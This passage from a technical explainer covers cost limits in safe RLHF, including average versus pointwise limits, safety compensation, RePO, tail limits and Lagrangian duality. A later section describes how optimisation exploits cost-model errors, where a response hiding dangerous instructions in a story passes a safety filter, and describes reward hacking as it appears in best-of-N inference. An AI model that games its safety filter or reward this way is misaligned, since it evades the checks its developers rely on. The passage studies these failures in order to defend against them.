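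The ideal rule selects the response with the highest reward, which need not be the most probable one. The same formulas make this search hard too. Let the responses be strings of m zeros and ones, and let the reward be 1 if the string satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. Each reward is easy to compute, but a program that always found a response with the highest reward would solve SAT. Huang and colleagues also reuse the earlier result directly by taking the logarithm of a response's probability as its reward.

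Finding a merely good response is also hard in the worst case. Every string that fails has a reward of zero, so a program guaranteed to reach even one per cent of the highest reward would also solve SAT.

The cost limit can create the same difficulty. If strings that satisfy the formula cost 0 and all others cost 1, then finding any response within a limit of 0.2 solves SAT. If a refusal is known to meet the limit, the developer can fall back on it, but finding a better response may still be hard.

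### The knapsack problem

A cost limit can also make a problem hard when the reward alone would be easy to maximise. Suppose a model preparing a report has a budget of 50 and can buy three data sources, with values of 60, 100 and 120 and prices of 10, 20 and 30. An action is a set of sources, and its reward and cost are the sums of their values and prices. Without the budget, the best action is to buy all three.

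| Sources bought | Value | Price | Within the budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 60 | 10 | yes |
| 2 | 100 | 20 | yes |
| 3 | 120 | 30 | yes |
| 1 and 2 | 160 | 30 | yes |
| 1 and 3 | 180 | 40 | yes |
| 2 and 3 | 220 | 50 | yes |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 280 | 60 | no |

The best set within the cost limit is sources 2 and 3, with a value of 220. Eight sets are easy to check, but 60 sources would give more than 10^18 sets. Choosing the best set is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard.

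If the budget limits the average price instead, the policy ranks the sources by value per unit of price, which gives 6, 5 and 4, and buys them in that order until the money runs out. Sources 1 and 2 cost 30 together. The remaining 20 is two thirds of the price of source 3, so the policy always buys sources 1 and 2 and buys source 3 with probability 2/3. The expected price is 30 + 2/3 × 30 = 50, and the expected value is 160 + 2/3 × 120 = 240. With 60 sources, a computer would only have to sort 60 numbers, which takes very little time.

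This works because the expected value and the expected price depend only on how likely the policy is to buy each source, not on which sources it buys together. The eight unknown probabilities therefore reduce to three. With 60 sources, more than 10^18 probabilities reduce to 60.

Like any policy that meets the limit only on average, this one can exceed it, and two times in three it does, spending 60. It also doesn't help much in solving the strict problem, because it always buys source 1, which is not in the best set within the limit.

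### What an average limit leaves unsolved

The knapsack problem became easy because its values and prices are sums over separate sources, but text rarely has this structure. The helpfulness of an answer isn't the sum of the helpfulness of its words. For example, adding a single "not" can turn good medical advice into dangerous advice.

Without such structure, the problem with an average limit is at least as hard as finding the best response. If every response has a cost of zero, the limit has no effect, and a best policy gives only responses with the highest reward. If the reward is also 1 for strings that satisfy a formula and 0 for all others, a single response drawn from such a policy would solve SAT. As under the pointwise rule, randomising can't help.

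When the limit does have an effect, one has to do the same search with a different score. The best policy mixes responses that maximise r − λc, where λ is the weight on each unit of cost. In the example with three responses, λ is 15. B and C both score 2.5 and A scores 1, so the policy mixes B and C. With 10^470 responses, one still has to find the strings that maximise r − 15c, which is another reward function over strings. In the data source example, λ is 4. Sources 1, 2 and 3 then add 20, 20 and 0 to the score of any set that includes them, so one can decide on each source separately.

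Even fast methods for solving linear programmes take longer as the number of unknowns grows, so they are useless when there is one unknown for each possible text.

A KL penalty, which keeps the new policy close to a reference policy, changes the difficulty without removing it. Huang and colleagues give the exact solution for a reward r and a penalty of weight β:

π(a|x) is proportional to π_ref(a|x) × exp(r(x,a)/β).

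Here π_ref is the reference policy. With a cost limit, r − λc replaces r. Evaluating the formula requires no search for a maximum, but turning its values into probabilities requires dividing them by their sum over all responses. Suppose the reference policy gives every string of m zeros and ones the same probability, and the reward is again 1 for the N strings that satisfy a Boolean formula and 0 for the rest. The sum is then 1 + (N/2^m) × (exp(1/β) − 1). Anyone who knew this sum could work out N, and computing N is #P-hard, so computing the sum exactly is #P-hard too.

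### Settling for a policy that can improve

Developers avoid the exact computation by sampling responses, scoring them and adjusting the policy, as in ordinary training on human preferences, but with r − λc as the score. The amount of computation depends on how many responses they sample, not on how many are possible. This usually improves the policy, but doesn't guarantee that it is close to the best one.

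For language models, this is probably the main practical benefit of choosing a policy instead of an action. The smallest possible edit to a text replaces a whole token and may reverse the meaning, whereas a policy's probabilities can change by tiny amounts. A program can therefore estimate which small adjustment to the probabilities would raise the expected reward or lower the expected cost.

How well this works depends a great deal on how much probability the starting model already gives to the best responses, which Huang and colleagues call coverage. If the best response has a probability of 1%, then 300 draws will include it about 95% of the time. But if a formula with 100 variables has only one solution, the model that Pachet and Roy build from it gives that solution a probability of 2^-100, and no realistic number of draws will find it. Huang and colleagues point out that their guarantees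 avoid the NP-hardness only because they assume enough coverage.

They also tested the idea on six tasks with seven models, drawing 50 responses to each prompt and keeping the one with the highest probability under the model. This often gave more accurate answers than picking the most probable token at each step. Training on human text seems to give models reasonable coverage of good answers on tasks like these. But sampling could still miss a response far better than anything the starting model would normally write.

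### Cases with exact solutions

Exact methods do work when the list of options is short. If a prompt has 100 prepared answers, all of them can be scored. A best policy needs at most two of them, so checking the 100 single answers and 4,950 pairs is enough. The same method works for 100 answers sampled from a model, but the result is only the best policy for that sample.

Finding the most probable response is also easy when a single response has more than half of the total probability. Huang and colleagues prove that picking the most probable token at each step then finds it. The response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and a product of probabilities can't exceed any of its factors, so each token must have a probability above one half.

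A knapsack problem is also easier to solve when the prices are small whole numbers, because a program can fill in a table with the best value for every total price up to the budget.

The problem of choosing which models to use for a task is often small enough to solve exactly. *BAMAS* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) builds teams of language models under a budget. It estimates the cost of a call to each model, then solves an integer linear programme in which every unknown is a yes or a no. Each model has a weight, set so that one stronger model always counts for more than all the weaker ones the budget could buy. The experiments used two models, DeepSeek-V3 and the cheaper GPT-4.1 nano. At their prices, a call with 500 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs 685 millionths of a dollar for DeepSeek-V3 and 250 millionths for GPT-4.1 nano. With a budget of 2,000 millionths, GPT-4.1 nano gets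 a weight of 1 and DeepSeek-V3 a weight of 9, and the best team has two of each.

The programme solves only a simplified problem exactly. It uses a public leaderboard to estimate how well the models would do the task, and its token counts are also estimates. It also leaves out how the models should work together, so Yang and colleagues train a policy to choose among four arrangements, such as a chain or a planner directing the others. Their full system matched the accuracy of other ways of building teams at up to 86% lower cost.

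A solver can also be part of the policy. Kong, Satish and colleagues (2026) do this in *Latent Spherical Flow Policy for Reinforcement Learning with Combinatorial Actions*, for actions such as routes and schedules, which must satisfy strict rules. To choose a route, their network draws a random set of costs for the roads, and a solver returns the permitted route with the lowest total cost. The policy is therefore random, but every action is feasible. They prove that when the number of permitted actions is finite, the right distribution over costs can reproduce any policy over them. Across their tests, the method beat the best earlier methods by 20.6% on average.

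This would be an attractive way to enforce a pointwise constraint on a language model if anyone could write the constraint in a form a solver can use. It is easy to describe a budget or a road network in that form, but hard to describe "not harmful" that way.

### How far the hardness results reach

NP-hardness describes the worst case. If P (the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly) differs from NP, no fast method handles every instance of an NP-hard problem, but the instances people care about may still be easy. In *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the theorist Lance Fortnow notes that good tools now solve or closely approximate many practical NP-complete problems (the hardest problems in NP), and he treats NP-completeness as a reason to try other approaches. The theorems also concern whole families of models and formulas of growing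 size, so they prove nothing about one trained network with a fixed maximum length.

Geh and colleagues searched for the most probable way to divide a sentence into tokens, and the running time grew exponentially with the sentence's length. In the sentence they tested at increasing lengths, the search never found a division more probable than the standard one. But they also found a word for which the standard division had only 0.04% of the probability and another had 99.48%. Assuming that the standard division is the most probable can therefore be badly wrong even if it is usually right, and it is hard to tell when without an exact method.

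Nobody has proved that P and NP are different. If they were equal, all the NP-hard searches described here would have fast exact methods, at least in theory. In early November 2026, Fortnow confirmed in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity) that the question was still open, although AI had recently settled many others. Later that month, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) put the chance that P and NP differ at 96%, after AI systems had proved an algebraic version of the conjecture.

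A stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, stated that solving 3-SAT, the version of SAT with at most three variables in each bracket, takes at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables and some fixed c above zero. Researchers used it to argue that many searches must take exponential time. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, as Fortnow describes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains a separate refutation. Both refutations give algorithms that can also count the solutions. The hypothesis can therefore no longer support the claim that finding a model's best response takes exponential time. The proofs of NP-hardness and #P-hardness never used it, so they still hold.

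The new algorithms won't speed up any search in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's method tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow expects the method will never beat the SAT solvers people already use. It also doesn't improve on the best algorithms for Subset Sum, a special case of the knapsack problem in which each item's value equals its weight. Those algorithms still take about 2^(n/2) steps for n items.

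## Choosing the cost, the threshold and the kind of limit

A policy can meet a badly chosen limit and still do harm, because any method a developer uses to improve the policy works towards the limit as written. In the example with three responses, the costs and threshold were given. In practice, a developer has to decide what the cost measures, how much of it to allow, and whether to limit its average or something stricter.

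### What the cost measures

The simplest cost is an indicator, which is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other, so the threshold is a violation rate. A threshold of 0.001 allows a thousand violations in a million responses, and people can check the limit by counting harmful responses. The drawback is that a mild insult and working instructions for a poison both have a cost of 1.

A cost score that starts at zero and rises with the harm can distinguish mild harm from severe harm. The threshold d then limits the average severity, but very different policies can have the same average. If d is 0.2, every response may score 0.2, or one in five may score 1 and the rest 0. The limit still caps the share of bad responses. If a share s of the responses score at least t, the average is at least s × t, so s can be at most d/t. In this example, at most 40% of the responses can score 0.5 or more.

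A signed score has no such cap. Safe RLHF (Dai et al.) gives unsafe responses a positive cost and safe ones a negative cost. If safe responses have a cost of −10 and unsafe ones a cost of 5, a policy can be unsafe two thirds of the time and still have an average cost of zero. If safe responses have a cost of −50, it can be unsafe ten times out of eleven.

The further a response's cost can fall below the threshold, the more excess cost it can make up for elsewhere. In the example, the threshold is 0.2 and the lowest cost is zero, so no response can make up for more than 0.2 of excess. Negative costs are not a problem in themselves, because subtracting 0.2 from every cost and setting the threshold to zero would make some costs negative but leave the same policies feasible.

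A very negative score is also hard to justify as a measure of extra safety. Part of the Safe RLHF cost model's training treats the score as the log-odds that a response is unsafe. Taken literally, a score of 5 means a 99.3% chance of being unsafe, 0 means 50%, −5 means 0.7% and −10 means 0.005%. Moving one response from −5 to −10 therefore reduces its chance of being unsafe by less than one percentage point. In an average of scores, however, that offsets moving another response from 0 to 5, which raises its chance of being unsafe by 49 points.

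An average limit depends on the spacing of the costs, whereas the pointwise rule depends only on which costs exceed the threshold. Suppose a developer squares the threshold and every cost in the example, so that B costs 0.01, C costs 0.25 and the limit is 0.04. The pointwise rule still selects B. Under the average limit, the probability of C falls from 0.25 to 0.125, and the expected reward falls from 5.5 to 4.75. A developer who limits the average cost is therefore assuming that a cost of 0.5 is five times as bad as a cost of 0.1.

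### Where to set the threshold

An absolute threshold is a fixed number. In the example, a threshold below zero would rule out every policy, and one of 0.5 or more would rule out none. The highest expected reward is 4 at a threshold of 0.1, 5.5 at 0.2 and 7 at 0.3. A developer can use these figures to see how much more reward to expect if more risk is allowed, but has to decide how much risk is acceptable on some other basis, such as a regulation or the record of an earlier product.

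The alternative is to require an improvement on the reference policy. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, require the new policy to beat the reference policy on each safety score by a chosen margin b. For a cost, this means

E_π[c] ≤ E_ref[c] − b,

where the subscripts show which policy the responses come from. For a given reference policy and cost model this is the same as an absolute threshold of d = E_ref[c] − b. If the reference policy gives B and C equally often, its expected cost is 0.3, and a margin of 0.1 amounts to a threshold of 0.2.

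The margin is more useful when the cost scale has an arbitrary zero. A cost model trained only on comparisons learns how much worse one response is than another to the same prompt. Adding 3 to the cost of every response to one prompt leaves these comparisons unchanged, so the training data can't be used to tell which version is right. The addition may push a policy over an absolute threshold, but it doesn't change whether the policy meets a margin, because it raises the reference policy's average cost by the same amount. Huang and colleagues also use margins to train directly on people's preferences, without separate reward and cost models.

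A margin of improvement doesn't show how harmful the new policy is, though. A policy that cuts the violation rate from 40% to 30% meets a ten-point margin, but three in ten of its responses are still harmful. When the cost is an indicator or a sum of money, a cost of zero has a clear meaning, so an absolute threshold is easier to defend to the people who bear the cost.

### How harmless prompts pay for risky ones

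Suppose the example prompt makes up half of the traffic. The other half is a harmless prompt, such as a request for a synonym, whose responses all have zero cost. A limit of 0.2 on the average over all prompts now allows an expected cost of 0.4 on the risky prompt. The best policy gives C with probability 0.75 instead of 0.25, because 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.4. The expected reward on that prompt rises from 5.5 to 8.5. The prompt is as risky as before, but its users are three times as likely to get the full answer because the rest of the traffic is harmless.

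If the risky prompt makes up a share s of the traffic, its expected cost can be as high as 0.2/s. At s = 0.4 this is 0.5, the cost of C, so the policy can give C every time and still meet the limit. For a general assistant, the risky share is surely much lower than 0.4, so the limit would not restrict the risky prompt at all. If risky prompts make up 1% of the traffic, a developer who wants their expected cost to be at most 0.2 must either set the overall threshold to 0.002 or leave the harmless prompts out of the average.

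### Safety compensation in training

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, seem to have been the first to state this problem clearly for language models. They call it "safety compensation". In their smallest example, a model gives one response to each of two prompts, with costs of −10 and 5, and the threshold is zero. The average cost is −2.5, so the model meets the limit even though the second response is unsafe.

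They also looked for the effect in training. They chose three sets of prompts: one on which the average cost of their starting model, Alpaca-7B, was above zero, one on which it was close to zero, and one on which it was below zero. On the set where the average already met the limit, nearly half of the responses were unsafe. They trained the model on each set five times with different random seeds. With Safe RLHF, about a third of the responses in each batch of 128 were still unsafe at the end. One would expect this from the formula, because once the average cost is within the limit, training doesn't have to remove the remaining unsafe responses and can concentrate on increasing reward.

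### Counting only the excess

Peng and colleagues' remedy, rectified policy optimisation (RePO), replaces the cost c with max(c, 0), which leaves positive costs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For two responses that cost 5 and −10, the average is then 2.5 instead of −2.5. For a nonzero threshold d, the corresponding quantity is max(c − d, 0), the amount by which a response's cost exceeds the threshold.

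RePO requires the average of max(c, 0) to be zero, which is equivalent to the pointwise constraint. If every response the policy can give costs at most zero, every term in the average is zero. If the policy can give even one unsafe response, the average is positive, because no term can be negative to offset it.

In the example, the excess max(c − 0.2, 0) is zero for A and B and 0.3 for C. Limiting the average excess to zero rules out C, so the best policy always gives B and earns 4. A limit of 0.03 would allow C one time in ten and raise the expected reward to 4.6. A developer can also use the excess to set a softer limit like this, under which safe responses still don't offset unsafe ones.

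During training, RePO penalises only unsafe responses, by subtracting λ × max(c, 0) from the reward, and raises λ for as long as the model gives unsafe responses. The result only approximates the pointwise constraint, because Peng and colleagues cap λ and a real language model never gives a response a probability of exactly zero.

The method was tested on Alpaca-7B and the smaller Llama3.2-3B. The cost model used in training judged one set of responses, and OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o judged responses to mostly different prompts.

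| Starting model | Training | Change in reward | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | none | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
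| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Safe RLHF result for Llama3.2-3B shows compensation most clearly. Its average cost of −6.92 is well within the limit of zero, but the cost model still classified almost a quarter of the responses as unsafe.

RePO scored higher than Safe RLHF on both reward and safety. RePO's stricter limit can't raise the best achievable reward, so at least the Safe RLHF runs must have fallen short of the best policy, and part of the gap may come from how well each run went. The comparison also wasn't fully controlled. For Alpaca-7B, Peng and colleagues used the published Safe RLHF model instead of training their own, and for Llama3.2-3B they trained the policy at a lower learning rate with Safe RLHF than with RePO.

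No other group seems to have repeated the experiment, but Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, give the same reason for moving away from average limits. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, come closest to a reply. They keep the limit on the average because, they say, enforcing it on every sample would lead to "brittle max-violation optimization". Their method also uses a maximum, but takes it after averaging, with a penalty of λ × max(E[c] − d, 0). If two responses have costs of −10 and 5 and the threshold is zero, the average is −2.5, so the penalty is zero and the unsafe response goes unpunished. Their own costs run from 0 to 1, which limits how much a safe response can offset an unsafe one. The brittleness objection applies better to a method that concentrates on the single worst response than to RePO,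 which averages the excess over a batch.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds to Safe RLHF a statistical guarantee that the average cost is within the limit. Even with this guarantee, a policy can meet the limit by offsetting high-cost responses with low-cost ones.

### Limits between the average and the pointwise rule

Several other limits are stricter than the overall average but looser than the pointwise rule. The table shows the best policy for the risky prompt under each, when the risky and harmless prompts each make up half of the traffic. Only the limit in the top row covers both prompts together. The threshold is 0.2, and the tail limits use a share of ε = 5%.

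| Limit | Condition | Probability of C | Reward on the risky prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | E[c] ≤ 0.2 | 75% | 8.5 |
| Average for each prompt | E[c given x] ≤ 0.2 | 25% | 5.5 |
| Probability of exceeding the threshold | P(c > 0.2 given x) ≤ 0.05 | 5% | 4.3 |
| Average of the worst 5% | CVaR ≤ 0.2 | 1.25% | 4.08 |
| Cantelli | 19σ² ≤ (0.2 − μ)² and μ ≤ 0.2 | 0.3% | 4.02 |
| Pointwise | c ≤ 0.2 for every response | 0% | 4 |

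Limiting the average cost for each prompt stops low costs on harmless prompts from offsetting high costs on risky ones, but it reduces the reward on the risky prompt by 3 units. Responses to the same prompt can still offset one another. This approach also needs as many limits as there are prompts, and Pandit and colleagues call it tedious to set a separate penalty weight for each. One limit for each category of prompt, such as medical questions, would be a reasonable compromise.

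A limit on the probability of exceeding the threshold is easy to explain, but it does not restrict the size of the excess. If C's cost were 50 instead of 0.5, the policy could still give it to one user in twenty.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst cases, takes the size of the costs into account. If the policy gives C with a small probability p and otherwise B, the worst 5% of responses consist of all the Cs and enough Bs to make up the 5%. Their average cost is 0.1 + 0.4 × p/0.05, which reaches 0.2 at p = 0.0125. A policy that meets this limit also meets the limits on the probability and on the average for the prompt. With a share of 100% instead of 5%, CVaR is the plain average, and as the share shrinks towards zero, the limit approaches the pointwise rule.

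Liu and colleagues apply CVaR to the reward instead of limiting the cost. For each prompt, they maximise the average reward of the worst fraction of responses, after a KL penalty. A small fraction suits medical advice, where a rare failure can be serious, but it can make a model needlessly unhelpful in casual conversation. They doubt that one fraction suits every use, so they train a single model that takes the fraction as an input, and an operator can change it without retraining.

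Estimating the worst cases takes many samples. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that the simplest way to sample the worst cases discards all other responses. If the worst cases are the worst 5%, this method discards 19 of every 20 responses.

### A limit from the mean and the variance

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, avoid this waste by using only the mean μ and the variance σ² of the cost. Cantelli's inequality says that a cost at least k above the mean has a probability of at most σ²/(σ² + k²), whatever the shape of the distribution. Setting k to the distance between the mean and the threshold d, and requiring the bound to be at most ε, gives

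(1/ε − 1) σ² ≤ (d − μ)², with μ ≤ d.

Any policy that meets this condition also meets the CVaR limit and the probability limit. The condition is very cautious because it has to hold for the worst possible shape. In the example, it allows C about three times in a thousand, compared with fifty under the probability limit.

Tangri and Calliess tested their method on two simulated robots and a small grid world, with the allowed chance of exceeding the budget, ε, set to 2%. On a walking robot with a battery budget, it exceeded the budget in 0.2% of runs and earned a reward of 81. A method with a CVaR limit exceeded the budget in 3.8% of runs and earned 123, while a method with no limit exceeded it in 69.4% and earned 1,321. The CVaR method broke the 2% limit because it estimated the tail of the cost distribution poorly. A bell curve with the same mean and variance as the walking robot's costs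 would have been even less accurate, putting the chance of exceeding the budget about two million times too low.

The paper doesn't test the method on language models, where it may suit some costs better than others. Its estimates are stable when most runs have a cost above zero, which is true of token counts but not of a harm score that is zero for nearly every response.

### Comparing whole distributions

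Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, aim for a condition on every cost level at once. The new policy should be no more likely than the reference policy to exceed any level t:

P_π(c > t) ≤ P_ref(c > t) for every t.

Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance. An improvement at one cost level can't make up for a deterioration at another, and this can lower the achievable reward. Suppose the reference policy in the example gives A half of the time, B 40% of the time and C 10% of the time. Its expected cost is 0.09 and its expected reward is 3.1. A policy that gives B 90% of the time, A 10% of the time and never C has the same expected cost and an expected reward of 3.7. Dominance rules it out because more of its responses cost at least 0.1. No policy that meets the condition can have an expected reward above 3.1 in this example, because the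 responses with higher rewards also have higher costs. With real models, any gain in reward has to come from better responses at the same cost.

The paper's training method enforces a weaker condition than dominance. It sorts each policy's costs from lowest to highest, compares them position by position, and requires the average improvement to reach a set amount, counting positions where the new policy is worse as zero. If the reference policy always costs 0 and the new one costs −20 half of the time and 15 the other half, the average improvement is 10, even though half of the responses are much worse. With equal weights, this condition is looser than requiring the average cost to fall by the same amount. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't establish dominance by itself, but say that the deteriorations typically shrink towards zero during training.

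They also let the developer give more weight to the most costly positions. In tests on Qwen2.5-3B, the cost model classified 93% of the Safe RLHF responses as safe. The figure for the new method was 92% with equal weights and 97% with all the weight on the worst cases, as in CVaR. Three smoother weightings reached about 96% and were about as helpful as Safe RLHF, while the CVaR version was less helpful. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, GPT-4o-mini rated the responses of one smoother version less harmful than those of Safe RLHF 28% of the time and more harmful 20% of the time. The version with equal weights did no better than Safe RLHF on either test. The benefit therefore seems to come from the extra weight on the worst responses, not from comparing whole distributions.

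### When the plain average is the right choice

A limit on the plain average is right for costs that matter only as a total, such as tokens and money, but harm to individual users is rarely such a cost.

Limiting the average cost can still be adequate for harm if the cost is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and the developer is prepared to defend the violation rate for each main category of prompt. A tail limit then adds little, because the violation rate determines the whole distribution of costs within a category.

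An average is also much easier to estimate and optimise than a tail, which probably explains why it remains common. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, limit the average cost when choosing among responses from an unchanged model. They set the penalty for cost using a small sample of prompts and warn that it may be wrong if users' prompts differ from that sample.

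### When the cost model is wrong

All these limits are supposed to apply to the true cost, but software can apply them only to an estimate. If ĉ is the estimate from the cost model, then

E[c] = E[ĉ] + E[c − ĉ].

If the cost model underestimates the cost of the trained policy's responses by 0.05 on average, and the policy's estimated cost is 0.2, its true cost is 0.25. This average error can be much larger than the error on the responses developers used to test the cost model.

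Suppose the example also includes a response F, which hides dangerous instructions in a short story. Its reward is 9 and its true cost is 0.8, but the cost model estimates 0.1. If the reference policy gives F once in a hundred times, the mistake adds only 0.007 to the average error, which would be hard to detect in a test. But optimisation favours F over B because F has a higher reward at the same estimated cost, so even the pointwise rule selects it every time. A stricter kind of limit doesn't help, because F's estimated cost satisfies all of them.

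*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows how quickly a safety filter can fail as more responses are sampled. The paper studies a common procedure that samples N responses, discards those that a safety model rejects, and returns the one with the highest estimated reward. In its simplest case, the language model generates either a safe response or, with probability ε, an unsafe one that passes the filter and has a higher estimated reward. The procedure returns the unsafe response whenever it appears among the N samples, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^N. With ε = 0.01, this is 1% for a single sample, 63% for 100 samples and over 99% for 500. With a smaller ε, the safety model is more accurate on average, but the same failure still becomes likely with enough samples. In the paper's tests with language models, unsafe responses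 that had passed the filter also became more likely to outrank every safe one as N grew.

Staying close to the responses that the original model would give helps to some extent. Wachi and colleagues prove that if a share κ of the accepted responses is unsafe to begin with, a new policy raises that share to at most

κ + √(χ² × κ(1 − κ)),

where χ² measures how far the policy has moved from the original distribution of accepted responses. With κ = 1% and χ² = 1, the limit is about 11%, however many samples one draws. But staying close can't remove the unsafe responses that the filter accepted in the first place.

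The same pattern is well known for reward models. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that estimated scores keep rising after true quality has begun to fall, across training methods and model sizes. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the effect, but each round helps less than the last.

The evidence for cost models in training is weaker. In tests by Peng and colleagues, the cost model judged a larger share of Alpaca-7B's responses safe than GPT-4o did. The gap was 20 percentage points before training and 39 points after Safe RLHF. Over-optimisation would widen the gap in this way, but after RePO it was only 24 points. The two judges also assessed responses to mostly different prompts, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

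Cost models can also be too cautious. Pandit and colleagues tested their own cost model and the Safe RLHF cost model on the same 1,000 responses from a Safe RLHF model. Theirs classified 786 as safe, while the Safe RLHF cost model classified only 94 as safe. Human reviewers agreed with about nine in ten of each model's "safe" labels, so the Safe RLHF cost model had rejected at least 628 responses that people considered safe. One was advice to a novelist that a character can't realistically pick a lock without a lockpick and should call a locksmith. Pandit and colleagues attribute such errors to sensitivity to particular words and to training on comparisons, which forces one of two harmless responses to count as worse. They drew the prompts from their own test data, which may have favoured their model, but they found a similar gap on XSTest, an outside set of prompts that look dangerous but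 are often harmless.

On these prompts, limiting the average cost under the Safe RLHF cost model would have greatly reduced reward without making users much safer. By contrast, on the test prompts of Peng and colleagues, the published Safe RLHF cost model classified 90.6% of the Safe RLHF responses as safe. The two teams may have set up their models differently, but the same threshold evidently can't mean the same thing in both cases.

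A developer can allow for a known error in the cost model by lowering the threshold. If people check a sample of the trained policy's responses and find that the model underestimates the true cost by 0.05 on average, a limit of 0.15 on the estimate should keep the true average near 0.2. They have to check again after retraining, because the new policy gives different responses, on which the cost model may be less accurate.

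## Finding the policy by putting a price on cost

Developers usually enforce a limit on average cost by subtracting a price for each unit of cost from the reward, looking for the policy with the highest average result, and adjusting the price until the average cost meets the limit. With a single limit, the price is one unknown number, and the main training methods differ mostly in how they find it.

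### The Lagrangian

For a policy π and a price λ of at least zero, the Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = E[r] − λ(E[c] − d).

The formula subtracts λ for each unit of expected cost over the limit d and adds λ for each unit under it. This price λ is the Lagrange multiplier. The formula can also be written as E[r − λc] + λd. Since λd is the same for every policy, the best policy at a given λ is the one with the highest average score r − λc. We can look for it one prompt at a time, because only λ connects the prompts.

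In the example with three responses, the scores at several prices are:

| Price λ | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Best response | Best score + 0.2λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 10 | C | 10 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 5 | C | 7 |
| 15 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | B or C | 5.5 |
| 20 | 1 | 2 | 0 | B | 6 |
| 30 | 1 | 1 | −5 | A or B | 7 |
| 40 | 1 | 0 | −10 | A | 9 |

The last column is the dual function g(λ), the highest value of the Lagrangian at each price. It is never below the reward of any feasible policy, because a policy that stays within the cost limit has a Lagrangian at least as high as its reward. At a price of 20, for example, g(λ) is 6, so no feasible policy earns more than 6. The lowest bound is 5.5, at a price of 15. Giving B three times in four and C otherwise earns exactly 5.5, so no feasible policy can do better.

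Here the lowest value of the dual function equals the highest feasible reward, a property called strong duality. The bounds are useful even before the developer finds the right price. If a feasible policy earns 5, the developer can tell from the dual function's value at a price of 20 that no feasible policy earns more than 1 unit above that.

The price is also the rate at which the best expected reward rises as the cost limit increases. At a limit of 0.20 the price is 15, so raising the limit to 0.21 would add 0.15 to the best expected reward. The price is 30 for limits below 0.1, where the policy mixes A and B, and zero for limits above 0.5, where giving C every time is already within the limit.

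But the price alone doesn't determine the best policy, because no price gives that policy a higher score than every other policy. At a price of 15, B, C and every mixture of them have the same score, so the cost limit is needed to find the right proportions. Below 15, a program that picks the response with the highest score always gives C, which breaks the limit. Between 15 and 30 it always gives B, which leaves half of the allowance unused, and above 30 it always refuses.

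### Adding the KL penalty

Training usually includes a KL penalty as well, so the problem becomes

maximise E[r] − β KL(π, π_ref) subject to E[c] ≤ d,

where KL(π, π_ref) is the average of log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) over prompts and over responses drawn from π. For a given price, the solution has the closed form mentioned earlier, with r − λc as the reward. Chittepu and colleagues derive it for LARA (Lagrangian Reward Augmentation), their method for choosing among responses from an unchanged model. Take one prompt, write s(a) for the score r(x,a) − λc(x,a), and define

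π_λ(a|x) = π_ref(a|x) exp(s(a)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(a|x) exp(s(a)/β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives

s(a) = β log(π_λ(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) + β log Z(x).

Substituting this into the objective for any policy π gives

Σ π(a|x) s(a) − β KL(π, π_ref) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π, π_λ).

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are the same. The right-hand side is therefore highest when π equals π_λ, and its value is then β log Z(x). Averaging over prompts and adding λd gives the dual function:

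g(λ) = β E[log Z(x)] + λd.

This function has only one variable, the price λ, however many responses there are. Its slope at λ is d minus the expected cost of π_λ. If the policy is over the limit, the slope is negative, so the minimum is at a higher price. At the minimum, the expected cost equals the limit, unless the policy already meets the limit at a price of zero. The second derivative is the variance of the cost for each prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by β. It can't be negative, so the expected cost never rises as the price rises.

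Suppose that in the example the reference policy gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and β is 2. The reference policy has an expected cost of 0.28, which is over the limit of 0.2.

| Price λ | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Expected cost | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.004 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 9.79 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 8.58 |
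| 15 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 7.04 |
| 20.08 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 5.20 |
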